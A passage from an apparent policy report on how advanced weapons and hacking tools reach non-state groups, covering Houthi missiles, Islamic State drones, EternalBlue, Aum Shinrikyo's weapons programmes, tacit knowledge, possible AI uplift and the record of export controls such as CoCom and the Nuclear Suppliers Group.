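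Armed groups have nonetheless acquired better missiles since then. Some came from looted stores, above all in Libya, where rebels broke into an enormous stockpile in 2011. In *Persistent Perils*, Schroeder (2024) counts six advanced models held by armed groups in nine states between 2015 and 2023. Nobody had documented at least four of these outside government control before 2011. The Small Arms Survey (2026) later found that the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, have at least eight models, including a recent Chinese one that no other non-state group is known to have obtained.

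#### Iran and the Houthis

The Houthis are an armed movement that has controlled much of northern Yemen, including the capital, since 2014. Iran has supplied them with missiles, drones and the parts to build more, although the Iranian government denies it. Schroeder names Iran as a source of illicit portable missiles for the Houthis, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Iraqi militia Kataib Hezbollah.

An early seizure shows how hard it can be to prove who supplied weapons. In January 2013 Yemeni forces intercepted a sailing boat full of weapons off their coast, and US officials blamed Iran. The Federation of American Scientists collected press reports that disagree about the anti-aircraft missiles on board. Some called them Iranian-made, another described them as Russian designs, and later ones discussed Chinese weapons. A state can hide its role by sending weapons that another country designed or made.

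In April 2015 the United Nations Security Council banned arms supplies to the Houthi leaders and those acting for them. A panel of UN experts reported in January 2018 that missiles the Houthis had fired at Saudi Arabia were of Iranian origin, and that Iran had failed to prevent their transfer. Smugglers brought many of the weapons in small boats, often as components that the Houthis assembled in Yemen. Warships stopped some of them. US Central Command said that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis captured about 750 tons of Iranian munitions and equipment in one operation in July 2025.

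The size of the seizure suggests how much material was still moving a decade after the ban. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea and sank four. Naval patrols had made the Houthis harder to supply but had not cut them off. Their supplier was a government that could replace what it lost, so they did not have to find a corrupt exporter or a careless factory, as Khan's customers did.

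### Open purchase: the Islamic State's drones

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq in 2014, bought most of its drones from companies that also sold to hobbyists and photographers. A small camera drone cost from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Fighters used the drones to film propaganda and observe enemy positions, and later to drop small explosives.

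Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point traced part of the Islamic State's drone supply chain in a 2018 study. Siful Sujan, a Bangladeshi-born businessman who had lived in Cardiff, ran a group of technology companies with branches in several countries. After he joined the Islamic State, he and his associates used the companies to buy drones and related equipment. They dealt with at least 16 suppliers in at least seven countries, sometimes under false names. Some of the goods went to Turkey, where smugglers could take them across the border into Syria.

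Few of the sellers had reason to be suspicious, because the orders were low in value and each item had an obvious civilian use. Investigators eventually found the companies through their payments and business records, and a US air strike killed Sujan, the group's chief buyer, in December 2015. The group's best-known drone attacks came afterwards, which suggests that it found other people to buy goods that almost anyone could order.

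In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying a hidden explosive killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq and wounded two French soldiers. The group announced a drone unit the following January. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said that about 70 drones were in the air during one 24-hour period of the battle for Mosul, and that they nearly stopped the Iraqi advance. Rassler found that the group carried out between 60 and 100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria at the height of the campaign in 2017. The bombs were small, and the attacks became much rarer as the group lost the territory it launched drones from.

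In 2017 DJI, the Chinese company that made most of the world's consumer drones, changed its software to stop its drones from flying over parts of Iraq and Syria. Unlike a customs inspection, this kind of restriction works on drones that customers already own. But it covers only one maker's products, and users can remove it or build their own drones from parts. It also stops everyone else in the area from using the drones, including people fighting the group.

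#### From jihadists to cartels

Mexican drug cartels have since taken up armed drones too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. The hardware was on open sale throughout, so access to it cannot explain the whole increase; the cartels also had to learn how to use it.

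Both sides in the war in Ukraine rely on first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In July 2025 journalists reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly them. Kempkey and her colleagues point out that the attacks in Mexico were growing well before these reports, so Ukrainian training cannot have caused the early rise.

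If the reports are true, the cartels sent recruits abroad to learn a skill, and a volunteer who returns from Ukraine carries nothing that customs officers could seize. The recruiters who decided which foreign volunteers to accept were best placed to stop this transfer, but they had urgent reasons to accept people willing to fight.

### Theft and leak: the Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications. Buyers showed little interest. On 14 April 2017 the group published a large set of the tools for anyone to download. One of them, EternalBlue, let attackers use a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into other computers over a network.

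Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. Two people who worked for the agency, Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, went to prison for taking classified material home, but prosecutors never publicly tied either of them to the leak. Some former US officials suspected Russian intelligence, so the Shadow Brokers may have been either a non-state group or a state pretending to be one.

Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw on 14 March, a month before publication, reportedly because the NSA had realised what was missing and warned the company. But many users had not installed it. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment, began using EternalBlue to spread between computers. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days. The UK's National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 hospital and health trusts,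 and reported NHS England's estimate that the trusts had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, slowed the outbreak by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It entered Ukrainian companies through an update to widely used accounting software and then spread by several methods, including EternalBlue. It soon reached companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck, which each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A White House estimate put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. The US and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

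If these attributions are correct, two foreign governments used a secret American tool leaked by an apparently private group. Both governments already had skilled hackers, so it is hard to say how much the leak added to what they could do, though it certainly saved them work. Ordinary criminals gained more relative to their abilities, and some were soon using EternalBlue to take over computers and mine cryptocurrency.

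In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that hackers linked to China had used versions of NSA tools from March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the hackers had probably copied the tools from an attack on their own systems rather than stealing them. An agency that uses such a tool against a competent opponent therefore risks letting the opponent copy it.

The CIA could count missing Stinger missiles and try to buy them back. The NSA could do neither with its hacking tool after it leaked in April 2017, because buying one copy would have left all the others in place. The most useful measure was installing Microsoft's patch, which protected organisations from WannaCry's method of spreading regardless of who had the tool.

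### Which technologies spread to violent groups?

In *Power to the People* (2020), the American security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that violent groups rarely adopt the most advanced technology of their time. They favour things that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to buy and hide, and useful for many purposes, and that people can modify in ways the inventor did not expect. She adds that a technology spreads faster if it works well with other new inventions or has strong symbolic appeal. Cronin calls this "lethal empowerment".

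She also distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed one, such as the development of nuclear weapons, states and a small elite decide who gets access. In an open one, the public can buy the technology, experiment with it and put it to new uses.

Cronin's main early example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. Factories in many countries soon made it. Anarchists and other revolutionaries adopted it, encouraged by a radical press that celebrated bombings. Cronin collected records of attacks in 52 countries between 1867 and 1934 and found that they became more frequent as the price of dynamite fell. Other things also changed in those decades, and the reviewer Luigi Lonardo complained that she implies a causal link between easier access and greater violence without properly explaining it.

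Her other major example is the Kalashnikov rifle, which Soviet designers developed after the Second World War. It was durable, cheap and easy to learn, and it became a symbol of revolution. Cronin links its spread to a rise in insurgents' success rate after 1945. The rifle fits her argument less well than dynamite does, because the Soviet government at first kept it secret and then distributed it to allies and armed movements to gain influence. Private groups therefore often got the rifle through a state's foreign policy.

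The cases above give mixed support to her theory:

| Technology | Cheap? | Simple to use? | Easy to carry or copy? | On open sale? | Who obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | No | No | No, but the designs were | No, though many parts and materials were | Iran, North Korea and Libya |
| Stingers | No, but free to the first users | Yes, with training | Yes | No | Afghan fighters and probably Iran |
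| Houthi long-range missiles | No | No | Only in pieces | No, though some parts were | The Houthis, from Iran |
| Commercial drones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Islamic State and cartels |
| EternalBlue | Free once published | For skilled users | Yes | Free to download after the leak | Criminals and, by US and British attribution, two states |

Commercial drones match her description almost perfectly, as expected, since she wrote with them in mind. Centrifuges match hardly any of it, and Khan's network is not known to have delivered them to a terrorist group. This is consistent with her theory, but it is a weak test because the same result would also be expected under many other theories.

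Cronin's list cannot explain how Afghan fighters got Stingers, which were among the most advanced weapons of their kind and which no Afghan commander could have bought from the manufacturer. It does explain why the CIA later had such trouble finding them, since one person could carry a Stinger on a camel and easily hide or sell it. The Houthis' long-range missiles fit the list even less well. They are neither cheap nor simple, and the movement has them because Iran chose to help.

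EternalBlue raises a different difficulty, because a leak can change Cronin's traits without changing the technology itself. Until April 2017 the code was secret, valuable and at the forefront of its field, so it would have counted as closed. Publication made the same code free overnight. Forecasts that rely on these traits therefore have to allow for leaks, including forecasts about AI models whose developers have kept the weights private.

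Cronin's list is most useful for explaining what private groups can get and keep using without a sponsor. It is less useful for explaining which weapons states decide to give them. The political scientist Deborah Avant raised a related objection, criticising Cronin for treating states as sources of order and non-state groups as sources of disorder. Avant also noted that the features that make a tool dangerous are often what make it useful, so restricting them makes the tool less useful to everybody else.

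### Border failures and state choices

Border controls failed to stop Khan's trade with Libya. Goods that several governments wanted to block passed through ports and free zones under false papers, and customs officers did not recognise them. Pakistan was at best negligent. Better inspections in Malaysia or Dubai might have caught some shipments, but they could not have made Pakistan's government investigate a national hero.

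The Stinger transfer broke no American control, because the US government was the supplier, but Washington later failed to recover the missiles. Iran's government supplies the Houthis deliberately, and weapons get through because the states enforcing the embargo have to find small boats in a large sea. A stricter Iranian export law would not help, because the government that would enforce it is sending the weapons.

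Most of the Islamic State's drone purchases involved no state supplier, and much of the trade would have been legal for an ordinary customer. Sanctions made it illegal to supply the group, but the sellers did not know who the customer was. Border controls failed to stop the drones from being smuggled from Turkey into Syria, but by then several companies that might have checked the buyer had already handled them.

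The NSA lost its tools because its security failed, regardless of where the thief was. The US government had also chosen to keep a flaw in widely used Microsoft software secret so that it could exploit it. If the NSA had told Microsoft earlier, customers would have had more time to install the fix, and the tool the Shadow Brokers published would have been less dangerous.

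## Why have non-state groups rarely mastered weapons of mass destruction?

Libya bought centrifuge designs and containers of parts from Khan's network but never enriched any uranium. Private groups have usually done worse with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons). After the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, several American politicians and scholars predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. Nothing on that scale had happened when *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited the predictions about 25 years later.

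Aum's failures are evidence that determined groups do not generally get the weapons they want. It had a great deal of money, trained scientists, several years to work and police who mostly left it alone. Yet it got nowhere with nuclear weapons, and its biological weapons hurt nobody, as far as anyone knows. Its chemical weapons did kill more than 20 people.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum in the mid-1980s and taught that the world would soon end. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised the group as a religion, which gave it tax breaks and made officials very reluctant to investigate it. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts Aum's net worth at under 430 million yen in 1989 and more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, in 1995. Those figures cover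 the whole organisation, and its spending on weapons is less certain. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says only that Aum had millions of dollars for unconventional weapons and was willing to spend them.

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and an even larger following in Russia. Asahara chose doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's best universities as his closest aides. One of them, Kiyohide Hayakawa, visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that he helped buy a Soviet-made transport helicopter, which passed through Japanese customs in 1994. Aum also used a front company to buy a 500,000-acre sheep farm in Western Australia, in an area with a known uranium deposit. Aum never got a nuclear warhead, although Hayakawa's papers contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices. The Senate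 staff could not tell whether he had ever negotiated with a seller.

#### The biological programme

Much of what outsiders know about Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Earlier investigators had shown little interest in the biological programme because it had caused no casualties.

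Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990 and lost badly. He then ordered his scientists to acquire botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and they later turned to anthrax. Over the next few years the cult released what it had made near the parliament, an airport, two US naval bases and other places. Nobody appears to have fallen ill. The anthrax was a vaccine strain, and a member who slipped into a vat of the supposed toxin almost drowned but showed no signs of poisoning.

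The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The way the group was organised made matters worse, because about a dozen leaders did most of the important work themselves and some exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. According to the study's summary, reprinted in Wittes, *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), keeping the work inside the leadership protected the secret but cut the programme off from people with the skills it needed.

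Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks Aum's programme faced so many obstacles that if it had overcome one, another would probably have stopped it. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) had already concluded from the failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people assumed. Bleek is more careful about generalising because he blames Aum's bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better.

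#### The chemical programme

Aum did much better with chemistry. Danzig thought a person with the right training could rely far more on written instructions, and the cult could buy the equipment and materials on the open market. In 1993 Asahara ordered his followers to develop sarin, a nerve agent, and they succeeded.

Aum members released sarin in a residential district of the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. The attack killed 8 people and injured about 140, according to trial records cited in the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. On 20 March 1995, five members released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush hour. The agency, which monitors Aum's successor groups, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, basing the injury figure on the number of victims who received government benefits. ABC News' *30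 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* reports that a fourteenth victim died in 2020 and that Aum killed 27 people in all, including some its members strangled or suffocated.

The damage could have been far greater. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's list of the crimes for which Asahara was convicted includes building a sarin plant, "nearly completed" by the end of 1994, to kill an unspecified number of people. Danzig and his colleagues concluded that the chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. They also warned against taking comfort from a group's early failures, since Aum failed repeatedly before it succeeded.

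Investigators for the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded in 2016 that the Islamic State had also used a chemical weapon, sulphur mustard, in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015. Both groups had unusual freedom from the police, the Islamic State because it governed territory and Aum because its religious status shielded it from officials. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a group needs a safe place to work as well as materials.

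### Tacit knowledge

Aum's biologists lacked what social scientists call tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from one another and find hard to write down. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they keep their balance.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) uses interviews with designers and the history of national programmes to argue that designing a nuclear bomb takes judgement as well as equations and diagrams. If every designer retired without training a successor, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A later team would have the documents, but it could not simply copy the old weapons and would have to work out much of the craft again.

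Physicists in the 1940s underestimated how much engineering an atomic bomb would require. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

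The history of espionage gives weaker support. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists did not test their own until 1949. But they needed most of that time to produce the plutonium, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the design was to follow.

In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists who had never worked on weapons to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. In about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. The experiment suggests that talented outsiders can recover more of the design knowledge than MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument might lead one to expect, but it did not test whether they could make the material or build the bomb. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*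 lists what else a country would need, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a very large project.

#### Biological weapons

Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, extended the argument to biology. She found that progress in the large American and Soviet programmes depended heavily on how managers organised the work and whether staff shared what they learned. The smaller programmes of South Africa and Aum met the same difficulties. In covert programmes, secrecy rules also keep members from learning from each other and from outsiders. In a book of the same name, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) concludes that these programmes rarely deliver what their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

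The anthrax letters of 2001 may support her point. Bleek counts them and Aum's efforts as the only two known non-state attempts to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air. The letters were posted to American news organisations and members of Congress, and killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had learned his skills over many years in a government laboratory. Export controls would not have applied to him because he lived and worked in the United States.

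### Money and organisation

A group that makes or buys a weapon must still learn to fight with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that adopting a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. High costs exclude poor states and most private groups. Deep reorganisation is hardest for old institutions with settled habits, even rich ones.

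Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, while the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is cost. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group must recruit and train people who will die in their first attack. Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily, especially if they had links to a group that already used it. Older organisations such as the Basque separatist group ETA and the Provisional IRA did not adopt it.

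By these measures Aum was a promising adopter, because it was rich and only a few years old, and Asahara could redirect its efforts whenever he liked. The theory therefore helps explain why Aum could attempt so much, but Ouagrham-Gormley's account of how knowledge spreads inside a programme better explains why the biological programme failed. Danzig and his colleagues also found a drawback to Asahara's complete authority. He could start and fund a programme quickly, but he put people with poor judgement in charge of it.

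Andrea and Mauro Gilli reached similar conclusions about military drones, which many people expected to spread easily. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) examines three kinds: flying munitions that circle before they strike, surveillance drones, and unmanned combat aircraft. Designing and making them takes laboratories, test sites and experienced engineers. Operators also need trained crews, communications, maintenance and people to interpret what the cameras record if they are to use the drones well. The Gillis found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt some of these systems, and concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were greatly exaggerated.

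The Gillis studied advanced drones, so the Islamic State's success with cheap camera drones doesn't refute their findings. But it does limit what follows from them, because a group that cannot build or run an advanced weapon may still do a lot of harm with a crude one. The Houthis got around the difficulty another way, by relying on Iran's industry for much of the hard work.

### What stopped Aum?

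Aum's failures show that money, materials and published information were not enough to master these weapons, but not that borders stopped the group. Materials controls, the police and lack of skill each had some effect, and their relative importance differed by type of weapon.

Controls on materials probably mattered most in the nuclear case. Aum had money, Russian contacts and land near uranium, but it had no enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments kept these materials at guarded sites, though security at some Russian sites was poor at the time. Making them from ore takes a large industrial plant. Customs checks would have mattered only if someone had first taken material from a guarded site, and they might not have stopped it, since customs officers had let Aum's helicopter through.

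The controls did little against chemical weapons. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described a "vast international supermarket" of weapons and weapons technology. Aum bought ingredients through dummy companies. Some American firms became suspicious about how these companies would use their products, and those sales fell through, but other firms asked too few questions. Japan had no law against making sarin until after the subway attack, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only in 1997. A group that tried to repeat Aum's purchases now would face more controls, so Aum's experience probably understates what controls can do.

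The biological programme is harder to judge. Aum decided not to order microbes from legitimate collections, and Bleek presumes it feared that the orders could be traced. Suppliers' records may have pushed it towards worse sources. This effect depended more on Aum's fear of the police than on any physical barrier, and it would have been just as strong for a purchase inside Japan.

The police did little to stop Aum, but arrests for an unrelated crime interrupted its weapons work. Police failed to link the cult to the murder of a lawyer and his family in 1989. When neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Evidence of suspicious chemical purchases was also available before the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). But when police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, Aum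 thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed. It did not resume its biological work until 1992.

Pressure from the police could also provoke an attack. In early 1995, after press reports about the investigations, Asahara expected another raid and ordered the subway attack to prevent it, according to the Public Security Intelligence Agency. Two days after the attack, the police raided the cult's headquarters, and they later arrested about 400 members. The police action ended the chemical programme, rather than a shortage of materials or a lack of skill.

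Lack of skill best explains Aum's failure with biological weapons. The group had time and money, and nobody intervened during its releases. But the evidence doesn't show how much skill was needed, because the group was also careless, secretive and easily distracted. A well-run team with an experienced bacteriologist might have got much further.

Lack of interest may be a bigger reason than any of these barriers that so few groups have mastered weapons of mass destruction. Few are known to have made a serious attempt, perhaps because guns and explosives already meet most of their needs. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The rarity of attacks with these weapons is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if more groups tried.

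### Could AI supply the missing skill?

Aum risked exposure if it consulted outside experts, who might refuse to help or go to the police. A group with a capable AI model could get advice without recruiting anyone, and if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would see its questions. AI could therefore weaken the trade-off between secrecy and skill, which Danzig and his colleagues thought other groups would face too.

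How much it weakens the trade-off depends on what tacit knowledge is. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". A model may help with the part that experts could explain but seldom write down, such as how to tell why an experiment failed. It is less likely to replace the part that depends on practised manual skill. Nobody has measured how large each part is for a biological weapon, and the proportions can change as companies sell more laboratory work as a service or automate it. Ouagrham-Gormley was optimistic that future biotechnology would not drastically lower the barriers. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a reader's notes on her book, disagrees with her about this and about her opposition to restrictions on publication.

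Better advice would not have solved all of Aum's problems. Its leaders carried on despite clear signs that their products did not work, and they told Asahara what he wanted to hear. An AI model might have helped them understand the failures, but someone would still have had to admit them and act on what they had learned.

Attacking a computer network requires hardly any physical skill, unlike building a biological or nuclear weapon. An attacker can test a program on a private machine, see within seconds whether it works, and try again at almost no cost. Aum, by contrast, spent years on biological weapons and never got one to work. People can also obtain a working program that they could not have written, as happened with EternalBlue. An AI system that can operate a computer may carry out some of the steps itself. Skilled attackers do have tacit knowledge, such as how to move through an unfamiliar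 network without raising an alarm, but a model can practise on simulated networks far more easily than in a laboratory. The history of biological and nuclear weapons is therefore a poor guide to how long lack of skill will hold back computer criminals.

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work with and without a model, and researchers have begun to run some. Written tests would be weaker evidence, since Aum's scientists had passed many exams. The trials would need to follow teams through a long series of dependent tasks, because a group can get faster at every step and still fail to finish. They should also compare the model with an internet search and with a human tutor. If novices with a model completed the whole series about as often as people with laboratory training, the barriers Ouagrham-Gormley describes would offer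 much less protection than they did in the 1990s. If novices improved on single tasks but their teams still failed to complete the series, that would support her emphasis on organisation.

For software, investigators would have to look at who is carrying out attacks, because a rise in the number of attacks could just mean that experienced criminals are working faster. Stronger evidence would be people with no record of skilled intrusions succeeding against well-defended targets, and files or account records showing that a model did the parts they could not do themselves.

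## What did export controls achieve before AI?

Western governments ran an embargo against the Soviet bloc for more than forty years. They later applied export controls to nuclear equipment, missiles, fast computers, encryption and hacking software. Some of these controls probably delayed the excluded countries by years, while others mostly inconvenienced honest customers. Their effect depended largely on how many suppliers had to agree and how easily a buyer could copy the item or buy an equivalent on the open market.

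### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. The United States and its allies, eventually 17 countries, used it to agree on what to withhold from communist states. They kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with military uses. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty behind it. Decisions had to be unanimous, and each government then applied them through its own laws. The secretariat had about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

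The Soviet Union had a far larger organisation for evading the embargo. A state commission drew up lists of what the arms industry needed, and the intelligence services helped to find it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), written by a panel that saw classified evidence, says this effort met more than 3,500 requirements between 1976 and 1980. The Soviet government estimated that about 70 per cent of the items it acquired in the West were under export control.

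Spies obtained some of this, which export controls can do little to prevent. But by 1990 most successful acquisitions came from legal purchases in countries outside CoCom or from diversion, in which someone exports an item lawfully to a permitted country and then sends it on to a prohibited one. The panel found that many governments outside CoCom lacked the money and technical staff to police re-exports. Their fines were low, the trade was lucrative, and some did not see the Soviet Union as a threat.

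#### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Companies in two CoCom countries committed the most notorious breach. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold a Soviet trading organisation four milling machines that could shape ship propellers 30 feet across. Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each machine was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes, and the four together cost $17.4 million.

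CoCom members had agreed not to sell the Soviet Union machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement, but Toshiba Machine sold it propeller-making machines with nine. The company told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls and told its own government that they were for less sophisticated machinery. Both governments approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more propeller-making machines, this time disguised as drilling equipment.

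Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the small trading firm that had introduced the buyer tried to blackmail his colleagues and then reported the sale to CoCom. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million.

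Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, so nobody seems to have had a good way of measuring it. The Soviet navy had also begun building quieter submarines before the milling machines arrived. Still, the sale shows why a few machines can matter. The Soviet Union did not need to copy them to benefit, because each one could make propellers for years.

#### How much did the embargo delay?

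US defence and intelligence officials estimated in 1990 that the Soviet Union was on average at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies. The United States led in 15 of 20 areas with military uses, up from 13 in 1986. These figures are consistent with a successful embargo, but the panel did not estimate how much of the gap the embargo caused. Soviet industry was bad at spreading and applying the technology it did obtain, so it would probably have lagged even without the embargo. An earlier panel had concluded in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that it was too soon to assess the latest changes to the controls.

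Later writers disagree about how well the embargo worked as a whole. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a "critical role" in the West's success. *The Crumbling Embargo* gives a less favorable account, in which America's allies sold the Soviet bloc more and more machinery in the 1960s while the United States kept stricter rules. In the 1980s the United States tried to stop sales of pipeline equipment and failed.

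Controls on personal computers became pointless once Taiwan and South Korea, which were not CoCom members, were making them. CoCom's members lifted controls on most of these machines in 1990 and dissolved the organization in March 1994. The embargo probably did delay the targeted countries in advanced machine tools and microelectronics, where members had few outside competitors, but there is no reliable estimate of the delay.

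### Nuclear and missile suppliers

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive, using Canadian and American technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States invited six other suppliers, including the Soviet Union, to join what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They soon agreed on a list of nuclear equipment that they would export only under international inspection, known as safeguards. But they could not agree whether a buyer had to accept inspection of all its nuclear sites or only those that used the imports.

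Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly opened British archives to explain what happened next. France refused to make inspection of every site a condition of sale and did not want a nuclear version of CoCom. The others could not persuade it, so they stopped meeting in 1978, leaving other problems unsolved, including dual-use goods. British officials knew by 1976 that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled dual-use items for its nuclear programme, but without a group to work through, arranging controls on particular items took several years. A.Q. Khan built his supply contacts during this period.

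The group met again in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, members adopted controls on dual-use items in 1992 and required buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear sites as a condition of new supply. They later added a catch-all rule for unlisted goods. Suppliers therefore took about 18 years after the Indian test to close gaps that some of them had recognised almost at once.

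#### Did the controls slow weapons programmes?

SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* points out that civilian supplies from abroad played a prominent part in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, and counts them all as export control failures. But a list of failures can't show how often controls worked, because a government that gave up early for lack of parts may never appear on it.

The physicist R. Scott Kemp is among the strongest critics of export controls. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) uses the basic gas centrifuge as its main example of a technology that has become easier to make. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technological barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing tools came to exceed what a centrifuge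 requires. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently. He accepts that a few states, such as Libya and possibly Iraq, could not manage a research programme well, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

The speed of weapons programmes complicates his argument. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that began dedicated weapons programmes before 1970. All succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that had started since, only three had succeeded, after about 17 years on average. Tighter controls are one possible reason for the slowdown, but Hymans mostly blames political leaders who managed their scientists badly. The two causes are hard to separate because the later programmes began under stricter rules and in states with weaker institutions.

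Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its strictest limits apply to exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Supporters often cite as a success the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The project had trouble getting foreign components, and Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s under American pressure. But North Korea never joined the regime, and it sold missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others, which gave those buyers a supplier outside the regime.

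### Resolution 1540

Supplier groups bind only their members, and Khan's network had found workshops in countries with weak controls as well as in member countries. After the network was exposed, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose duties on every UN member, including states that never signed the relevant treaties.

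The resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Governments must not help such actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid them from making, acquiring, moving or using these weapons. Governments must also guard and account for related materials, and maintain border and export controls.

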